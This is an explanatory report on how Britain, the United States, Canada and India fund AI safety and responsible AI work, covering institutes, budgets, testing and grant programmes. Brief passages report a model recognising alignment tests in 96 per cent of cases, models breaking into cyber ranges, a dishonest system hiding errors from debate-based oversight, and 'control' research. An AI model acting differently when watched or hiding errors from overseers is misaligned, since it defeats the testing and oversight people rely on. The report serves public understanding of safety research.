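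The annual report also describes effects outside universities, and the evidence for them varies. A project at Bangor University helped complete a technical standard on AI that imitates empathy, which the engineering body IEEE published in 2024. Anyone can read the standard and see which companies adopt it. A Birmingham project team says it secured wording on fundamental rights in draft European standards for AI. Outsiders will be able to check this claim once the final versions appear.

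The claims for AdSoLve are harder to accept. The report says that three NHS trusts piloted its toolkit, and that demographic bias in diagnostic tools fell by 15 per cent and clinicians' confidence in the AI's output rose by 20 per cent. It does not cite a study, explain how bias was measured or say how many clinicians took part. More confidence is also not necessarily an improvement, because PROBabLE Futures, funded by the same programme, found that people who trust a tool tend to stop checking it.

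No independent evaluation of Responsible AI UK seems to have been published, and the latest totals are from August 2025. UKRI planned to review the grant in its second year, but the result does not appear to be public. An outside evaluation would be valuable because people in this small field have several roles, so those best placed to judge the results often have a stake in them. Muffy Calder, for example, chairs the programme's skills work and is also a researcher on PROBabLE Futures. Such overlap is normal in British research, and the programme used reviewers from the wider research community to assess proposals.

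An evaluator could begin with the rejected applications. Reviewers presumably scored all 370 or so, and the teams that narrowly missed funding were probably much like those that narrowly won it. If the teams that narrowly missed did similar work with other money, the programme made less difference than its counts suggest, whereas it made more if most of them dropped the idea. This method would not work for the keystones, because three winners are too few to compare, but it might work for the smaller grants taken together.

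The evaluator would also have to decide what counts as success. UKRI listed six desired outcomes in its call, including wider acceptance of AI by industry, more public trust and faster adoption. A single programme can do little to change national opinion about AI, which depends much more on what the large companies do. A study that persuades a police force not to buy a bad tool would be a success for responsible AI research but would count against the goal of adoption.

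### The next UKRI budget

In February 2026, during the New Delhi summit, UKRI published its first AI strategy. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister and head of the British delegation, promoted "more than £1.6 billion in investment" there. This is UKRI's existing four-year AI budget for 2026 to 2030, so the summit added no new funding.

"Championing responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of the strategy's six priorities. The others are developing the technology; using AI in research; skills; innovation and adoption; and data and computing. By 2031 UKRI wants regulated industries to use AI systems they can show are safe and fair, and regulators to have better evidence. It also wants Britain to help lead the writing of global standards. It will fund research on subjects such as bias, safety and explaining AI decisions, and run programmes that bring together researchers, regulators and users.

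UKRI has not reserved a sum for any of this. Its press release lists aims for responsible AI but gives no figure. It does give figures for other parts of the strategy: up to £250 million for cloud computing, up to £137 million for AI in science and £36 million for a supercomputer in Cambridge. The government had already announced all three. UKRI promised a delivery plan, which might include a figure for responsible AI.

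One argument against a separate budget is that a requirement that changed how researchers spend all of UKRI's AI funding could achieve more than a specialist programme. Responsible AI UK costs about £7 million a year even at the headline figure, while UKRI's AI budget averages £400 million. Under the strategy, UKRI will support all its AI projects to work responsibly and will make suitable tools and training compulsory "where appropriate".

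But a requirement of this kind can easily become another form to fill in. It also would not have paid for the map of police AI. A team building a transcription tool has no reason to find out how 43 police forces use other developers' tools, so that kind of research needs people whose main job is to do it.

Responsible AI UK's grant ends on 31 March 2028, halfway through the new budget period, and the strategy does not mention a successor. Universities usually employ researchers on contracts that end with the grant, so many people now working on the keystones will have to start looking for other jobs in 2027.

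## The AI Security Institute: a laboratory inside the British government

The AI Security Institute, Britain's other main programme, employs its own researchers and tests advanced models for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Britain launched it at Bletchley as the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it had about 100 staff in a government building on Parliament Square in London. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

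### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside an initial £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. At first ministers wanted it to help Britain build and adopt large general-purpose models as well as make them safe. A month later Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. In the New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalls that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". The article traces the institute to that meeting, but the government had already committed the £100 million, so the meeting probably influenced the taskforce's priorities more than its creation.

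The taskforce's chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and early backer of Anthropic, who sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. He stayed on as chair when Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent institute in November 2023.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told it to concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. He also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the institute had included bias among the harms to society it planned to examine, so the change narrowed its remit.

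Kyle presented the change as a logical next step, and Hogarth said the institute had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's description fairly reflects the people it had hired, most of whom would be poorly suited to studying discrimination in lending. UKRI's grants to universities cover bias, but neither programme is designed to find discrimination that only testing a new model before release would reveal.

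### Staff, access and testing

The institute recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below pay at frontier AI companies. The New York Times reports that many of them turned down pay packages worth millions. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to stay long.

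If all 100 earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the institute's annual budget. Much of the rest presumably goes to computing, contractors and grants.

Companies give the institute access to models under voluntary agreements, often before release. Its testers examine what a model can do without safeguards and how well its safeguards hold against a determined user. They test these separately because a less capable model can have much weaker safeguards than a very capable one. When the testers find a weakness, they tell the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

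The institute has an incomplete view of the models because companies do not tell it how they train them. The public sees even less, since the institute publishes part of its research and shares the rest only with certain companies and government agencies. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but it makes the institute's work hard to judge from outside.

Parliament has had trouble getting answers too. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, then offered a date when members were away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Institute staff appeared before the committee on 13 October, after witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), *House of Commons Committee opens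 major new inquiry into AI security risks*).

### What the tests have found

In December 2025, the institute and its university partners published in *Science* one of the institute's largest studies, which measured how well chatbots change people's political opinions. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and the researchers compared their opinions before and after. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Model size and tailoring arguments to each person mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

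The study is hardly security research in the narrow sense, and it would have fitted just as well under the institute's old name. It is also relevant to OpenAI's decision in 2025 to stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk. However, changing an opinion in a paid experiment is easier than changing a vote.

The institute's cyber tests use simulated company networks. In one, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. By spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could do it much faster. One of them was Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had judged too dangerous to release publicly. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

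That network was small and weakly defended. The institute then built a harder one, with better protection and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into this network without help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

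The test conditions favoured the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. Even so, the institute concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity. This was an outside check on the company's own rating, but it came almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

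The institute also compared the hacking ability of downloadable models with that of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent Chinese downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a company restricts a dangerous model, defenders may have only about half a year to prepare before anyone can download something similar.

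Bengio's 2026 report warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The institute later reported a strong example in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend.

### The month when the models stopped coming

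In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute early access to Mythos 5.1. This was the first time the company had left it out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Some in Britain feared that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

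The government replied that Britain had the best-funded and best-resourced institute of its kind. It said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The reply did not address the main worry, whether a company could stop cooperating.

By 25 September, Anthropic had held back a model for the second time in a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. The explanation, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), was "Because they're American companies".

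The Trump administration dropped the request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance on international safety work. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The test of Mythos 5.2 suggests that access resumed.

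For a few weeks, a laboratory with a budget of tens of millions of pounds could not do part of its main job, and Britain's investment in it could not change that. A British law requiring companies to share models before selling them in Britain would have helped only partly. It would have given Anthropic a reason to cooperate, but the pressure from its own government would have remained, and a company facing both demands might have delayed its launch in Britain.

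### No power to stop a release

Sunak told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Companies can still choose whether to submit their models to the institute for testing. If its testers found that a model gave serious help with a biological weapon, they could warn the company and ministers, but the institute could not block the launch.

In November 2026 Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include the lack of any legal power to obtain models and the lack of a power to stop. Others concern independent checks on companies' safety claims, reporting of incidents, and controls on models that companies use internally. The Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, so ministers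 can't easily call such rules premature.

They have not rejected it. In September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four international guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. So far he has only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

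There is a reasonable case for keeping testers and regulators apart. Engineers may show a problem more readily to an adviser who will help fix it than to an official who can fine them, and the institute would need lawyers and an appeals process if its findings could keep a product off the market. This case supports giving that power to another body and letting the institute supply the evidence, but it does not explain why nobody in Britain should have it. Even so, a British ban, like the emergency switch that Mottley wants for Barbados, would not stop attackers in other countries.

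The institute does have the prime minister's attention. On 29 November its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the use of AI to build new AI models (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

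A transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that Burnham read from the letter in Parliament the next day and named the institute as one source of his proposals. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Few research bodies have such direct evidence of influencing policy. It is hard to say how much the letter changed, though, because Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and had been talking to company leaders himself.

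### A budget to stand still

The institute's allocation was £66 million in 2025/26, according to DSIT. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million a year for the next four years, or £240 million in all, and explained in a footnote that the money was "to maintain current operations".

In cash, £60 million is 9 per cent less than £66 million. Rising prices make the cut larger every year. If they rise by 2 per cent a year, the Bank of England's target, the figures look like this:

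| Year | Allocation | Value in 2025/26 prices | Cut since 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | £66.0 million | – |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | £58.8 million | 11% |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | £57.7 million | 13% |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | £56.5 million | 14% |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | £55.4 million | 16% |

With inflation at 3 per cent, the cut would reach 19 per cent by the last year. These figures may understate the cut, because the institute's costs probably rise faster than prices in general. It competes for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world, and testing an agent on a long task takes more computing than asking a chatbot a question. "Current operations" is also an odd target for a body whose subject changes every few months.

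The department could have afforded to give the institute more. Its research budget for the four years is £58.5 billion, and the institute's £240 million is 0.41 per cent of that, down from 0.47 per cent of £13.9 billion in 2025/26. So ministers planned to shrink the institute slightly while the department's research budget grew in real terms.

The cut was not obvious from the announcements. The Treasury first published the £240 million figure in June 2025, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan. In October, DSIT listed the same sum in its press release *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*.

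On 24 October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute in his Budget package, to keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the years in which the institute will receive the money. If it all arrives by March 2030 and the earlier £240 million is not cut, the total will rise by half, to £360 million. Spreading the extra £120 million over the three years to March 2030 would bring the annual budget in those years to about £100 million.

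That would more than reverse the cut. Raising the original £66 million in line with 2 per cent inflation would have taken about £37 million extra over the four years, less than a third of what Healey announced. The government argued that people and businesses will gain from AI only if public services and infrastructure can withstand the new threats. The timing suggests that events also influenced the decision, since the Budget followed the Hugging Face break-in, the row over access and a series of public warnings from AI researchers.

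The Budget also included £165 million for a biosecurity initiative with its own AI laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. A month later the prime minister's office spoke of another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. The £120 million is presumably part of that, so adding the two would probably count it twice. A reorganisation of departments may make the institute's funding harder to track. By September 2026 Narayan was working for the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but at the end of November the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT.

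### Money for other researchers

The institute spends some of its budget on grants to outside researchers. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 per project (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). Universities and non-profits in any country could apply, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*. The fund covered four areas: safeguards against misuse, alignment, ways for society to withstand the effects of AI, and "control", which means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if it has the wrong goals.

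The case for spending British taxes on foreign researchers is that talent is scarce and scattered, and Britain benefits from a better safeguard wherever it is invented. The UK government gave a more domestic reason, that the research would increase public confidence and so lead to more use of AI and more growth.

The institute launched a larger programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences (My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*). It offers researchers computing resources as well as grants. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told DIGIT that alignment was "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to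 £27 million, and the institute had chosen a first group of 60 projects in eight countries.

The institute invited proposals from fields that rarely appear in AI funding calls, including game theory, cognitive science and computational complexity theory. One problem is how a person can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. For example, a system might write a long proof that a piece of software is secure, which no human has time to check. In a method called debate, which Irving helped to invent, a second system attacks the proof and the first defends it, until they have narrowed the argument to a single step that a person can judge. The method fails if a dishonest system can hide its error in a proof too complex to search. Theorists want to work out mathematically when the honest side has an advantage, before a failure causes an accident.

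This work has few commercial buyers in the short run, so the case for public money is fairly strong. The partnership does risk a conflict of interest, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon now pay into a fund run by the institute, which may have to test their models. The risk is limited because the money goes to outside researchers, not the testers. Publishing how much each partner gave and who chose the projects would reduce it further. Because the £27 million comes from mixed sources, it is wrong to count it all as British public spending.

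### Safeguarded AI: proof instead of testing

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is another partner in the Alignment Project. The government set it up to fund research that might fail, and its programme directors have unusual freedom to choose projects. ARIA's own programme on AI risk, Safeguarded AI, started in 2024 with £59 million, about as much as the AI Security Institute was due to receive in one year. Yoshua Bengio joined the programme as scientific director.

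The institute's testers try a model on many tasks and report what it does, but the model may behave differently on a task they haven't tried. ARIA's researchers want a mathematical guarantee instead.

Take an AI system that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical description of the grid, including uncertainties such as tomorrow's wind. They then define a safety limit, such as a chance of a blackout below one in a million in any given hour. The AI system proposes a plan for running the grid and a proof that the plan meets this limit. A much simpler program, the gatekeeper, checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, the grid falls back on its ordinary controls. Nobody has to trust or understand the AI system, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

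The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the description. If the engineers forget that two power lines share a pylon, the gatekeeper may approve a plan that fails in the first storm. Grids, factories and some medical devices are regular enough for this approach to be plausible. It is much harder to define "safe" for a chatbot that talks to millions of people about any subject, or to describe a hospital network under attack by an inventive hacker. Safeguarded AI could therefore meet its goals and still leave testers to check most uses of frontier models.

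ARIA originally planned to train specialised AI systems to produce the plans and proofs. As general-purpose models became much better at mathematics, it appears to have shifted the programme towards tools that any capable model could use to write descriptions and check proofs. That would be a sensible change, since a small public programme had little chance of keeping up with frontier companies at training models.

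The government has funded ARIA more generously than it first funded the institute. The agency's total allocation rises from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, and DSIT says it will look for chances to increase the allocation further. Most of the money will go to subjects other than AI safety.

ARIA also faces a conflict of interest. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his post at the agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). She asked how the government would keep commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusing Clifford from particular decisions. Hogarth had sold his Anthropic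 shares when he joined the taskforce.

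## The United States and Canada: yearly appropriations and a five-year commitment

Britain's AI Security Institute has a rough budget until 2030. In early December 2026, its American counterpart had funding only until the 11th. Canada promised its AI Safety Institute C$50 million over five years. Researchers tend to prefer longer commitments, partly because they hope multi-year funding will protect their work from politics. The changes of leadership in the United States and Canada in early 2025 test whether it does.

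### How Congress funds an agency

The American testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST gets its funding through an annual spending law that also covers the Justice Department and several science agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

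The American financial year begins on 1 October and is named after the year it ends. NIST starts work on its budget request more than a year ahead. The Commerce Department and the White House budget office revise the request, and the president sends the result to Congress. House and Senate committees write separate spending bills, and the two chambers must then agree on one text for the president to sign. In *NIST Budget Update*, Gates and Szakal (2026) gave NIST's advisers a timeline that shows three budgets overlapping: a spending plan for 2026, a request before Congress for 2027 and early work on 2028.

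The process often runs late. Congress finished the 2026 law in January, more than three months into the year it covered. By September it had passed none of the twelve spending bills for 2027, so it passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at the previous year's level. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reports that both parties wanted to avoid another shutdown like the 43-day one of 2025, the longest in history. The resolution expires on 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, expects another extension. The White House has suggested 31 March, halfway through the financial year.

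Congress also passes authorisations, which set up programmes and state how much they may receive, but do not provide the money. In 2022, for example, Congress authorised $18.9 billion in the 2027 financial year for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main funder of American university research in computing. The president requested just under $4.0 billion, 79 per cent less, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The House spending bill would provide $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

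### Ten million dollars a year

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit in November 2023. According to the EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute started with a $10 million budget in March 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

The new government renamed the centre but left its budget almost unchanged. For 2026, congressional negotiators told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million through the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending.

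Several larger figures are in circulation, but most are proposals:

| Financial year | Amount for the centre | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | Starting budget |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Congress's instruction to NIST |
| 2026 | $11 million | NIST's own figure |
| 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | The president's request |
| 2027–2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation in a bill that a House committee approved |
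| 2027–2032 | $100 million a year | An amendment to that bill, which its sponsor withdrew |

The House Science Committee puts the president's request at $27 million, while Gates and Szakal put it at $28 million. The difference is probably about $1 million of routine adjustments to NIST's AI budget, which the committee lists separately and NIST's officials seem to have counted toward the centre.

The request would pay for 34 new jobs in NIST's AI work. About $11 million of the increase would go to testing American and foreign systems for capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, and for "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". None of this can start at full scale while the continuing resolution holds spending at the 2026 level.

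Some of the companies whose models the centre tests support a bigger budget for it, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to provide one. In April 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, asked the House committee in charge of spending for more than the existing $10 million. Their letter argued mostly on grounds of competitiveness, but also mentioned protecting the public from harm.

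Ten million dollars is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congress raised NIST's total budget from $1.157 billion in 2025 to $1.847 billion in 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee presented this as a rejection of the administration's proposed cut. But $663 million of the 2026 money was for projects that members of Congress had chosen individually, many of them outside NIST. Funding for NIST's own laboratories fell from $857 million to $844 million, though the president had wanted a much deeper cut.

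### A third name and new managers

By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and NIST now also uses it for ordinary commercial systems.

The centre works on both safety and trade policy. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, staff make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and follow competition between countries. Abroad, they are supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, much as American delegates did at the Paris and New Delhi summits.

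Some of this work overlaps with the British institute's. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is useful whether the government calls it safety or security. The centre's aims conflict when a test finds a problem with an American product, because the centre is also meant to encourage that product's use. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the American economy first among the centre's five priorities.

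The centre has had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, who had led the American delegation in New Delhi, and to the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

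By November, two former officials were describing an informal arrangement in which the centre's staff reported to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the centre will gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. Both could happen. An office near the president could more easily delay the release of a dangerous model, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a decision to allow a release was based on the evidence.

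In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The centre still publishes guidance, but the public can't learn from it what the tests found. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI. The centre has also issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing.

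No law defines what the centre must do or publish. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish the centre in law, under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called its $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Obernolte is working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader bill that would both establish the centre in law and limit state AI laws. Including those limits could win votes from opponents of state regulation but lose votes from its supporters.

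### TRAILS, a five-year university award

American agencies can also promise money for several years at a time. In May 2023, NSF and NIST announced a $20 million, five-year award for TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society. The University of Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell. NSF chose it through an expert-reviewed competition as one of seven new AI institutes that would share about $140 million.

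TRAILS studies how to involve the people an AI system affects in designing it, how to measure whether it is trustworthy, how people interpret its output, and how the public can take part in governing it. This is responsible AI in the broad sense. For instance, if a city wanted software to help decide who gets emergency housing, such researchers would ask tenants and caseworkers what counts as a fair decision before measuring the software's accuracy.

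The award averages $4 million a year, two-fifths of the testing centre's budget. The researchers still depend on annual budgets, though. NSF pays some grants in full at the start, but it usually supports large centres in yearly instalments that depend on available funds.

Congress has so far protected most of the pool from which NSF pays its grants:

| NSF budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2025, enacted | $9.06 billion |
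| 2026, enacted | $8.75 billion |
| 2027, president's request | $3.96 billion |
| 2027, House bill | $7.0 billion |

ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* describes the same pattern across science agencies in 2026, when the president proposed deep cuts and Congress largely refused. NSF estimates that the 2027 request would reduce the share of proposals it funds from 18 to 7 per cent. The administration also wants to close NSF's directorate for social and behavioural sciences, which covers subjects close to much of TRAILS's work.

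In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including many on diversity and misinformation, although Congress had not cut the agency's budget. An agency's total budget therefore does not show whether TRAILS, or any other institute, received everything it had been promised.

The administration has also changed who decides which research gets funded. An executive order of August 2025 requires senior political appointees to review discretionary grants. In April 2026, Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees NSF and approves its largest awards, and every seat was still empty in early July. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed a rule that would change how agencies award all federal grants. Critics said it would put politics ahead of merit. The Senate used the continuing resolution to stop the rule from taking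 effect, which gave researchers some protection that their multi-year grants did not, but this protection lasts only as long as the resolution.

### Canada's C$50 million

Justin Trudeau's government announced a C$2.4 billion AI package in April 2024 and included it in that month's budget. The package included C$2 billion for computing power, C$300 million to help companies develop and adopt AI, and C$50 million to retrain workers. The AI Safety Institute received C$50 million over five years, about 2 per cent of the package. Another C$5.1 million was for the office of a commissioner who would enforce a planned AI law.

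The institute's share averages C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, so Canada planned to spend somewhat less than the American centre did. The institute opened in November 2024, just before the international network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco.

Canada divided the work between two bodies. The National Research Council, the federal government's research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses. CIFAR, a Toronto research charity that also coordinates Canada's national AI research strategy, runs a programme for independent researchers. Academics propose most of the questions studied in that programme.

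One CIFAR team is working on how courts can deal with AI-generated evidence. Another studies AI systems that handle some dialects worse than others. In Britain, projects like these would fit better at Responsible AI UK than at the AI Security Institute, which ministers told not to focus on bias.

Canada's planned AI law failed in January 2025, when Trudeau suspended Parliament before the bill could pass. This left the commissioner with no law to enforce, despite what the budget had promised. Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as prime minister in March and appointed the country's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who wanted to put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits.

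The safety institute continued, and in July 2025 it joined the British institute's Alignment Project as a partner. The next federal budget, in November 2025, again concentrated on computing, with C$925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure. The government had already set aside C$800 million of that, so about C$126 million was new.

Carney and Trudeau belong to the same party, which makes this a fairly easy test. A Conservative government might have treated the institute differently.

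### What the length of a commitment can protect

Canada's five-year promise is also less firm in law than it sounds. Parliament approves spending one year at a time, and under the Financial Administration Act every government contract depends on Parliament having provided the money for that year. The promise is reliable mainly because a Canadian government normally controls the vote, and usually falls if it loses one on its spending plans. In the United States, Congress can reject the president's plans without bringing down the government.

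Researchers in the two countries therefore face different funding risks. Parliament is unlikely to cut a Canadian institute's funding, but the cabinet could change its mind. An American agency cannot rely on a budget figure until Congress has agreed on it, but Congress can protect the agency when the president wants to shrink it, as members of both parties did for NIST and NSF in 2026.

The American testing centre had about $10 million a year under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, so it is a poor example of yearly budgets leading to political cuts. The Trump administration changed its name, tasks, directors and managers. None of these changes required a change in its budget, so five years of guaranteed money would not have prevented them. A law that set out the centre's duties and required it to publish its results would have protected it better, and Obernolte's bill could still become such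 a law.

Longer commitments let a university offer a researcher a four-year contract and a laboratory buy equipment that takes a year to arrive. The American centre has to recruit engineers from some of the richest companies in the world without knowing its budget for the coming spring. During a shutdown, most civilian agencies also have to stop non-urgent work, and losing 43 days is serious in a field where a company can release several models in that time.

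A government that wanted to protect a programme from later budget votes could pay for all of it at the start. The seven AI institutes of 2023 would then have taken about $140 million from a single year's budget instead of roughly $28 million a year for five years, and NSF would have had to turn down more of that year's other applicants. Even then, an agency could cancel a grant before the university had spent the money. A commitment also protects weak research from ministers along with good research, and voters may want a new government to be able to end a programme that isn't working.

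## India and Singapore: responsible AI inside an industrial programme

India and Singapore, like Canada, have put responsible AI inside larger programmes to build national AI capacity. India sets aside 0.2 per cent of its programme for this work, while Canada gave its safety institute about 2 per cent of an AI package meant mainly to pay for computing power. Singapore has not published a figure.

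### Where the IndiaAI Mission's money goes

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this is about 104 billion rupees, or $1.2 billion. A member of parliament asked that December how the government had divided the money. The written reply, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), gives these amounts:

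| Component | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, for building Indian AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

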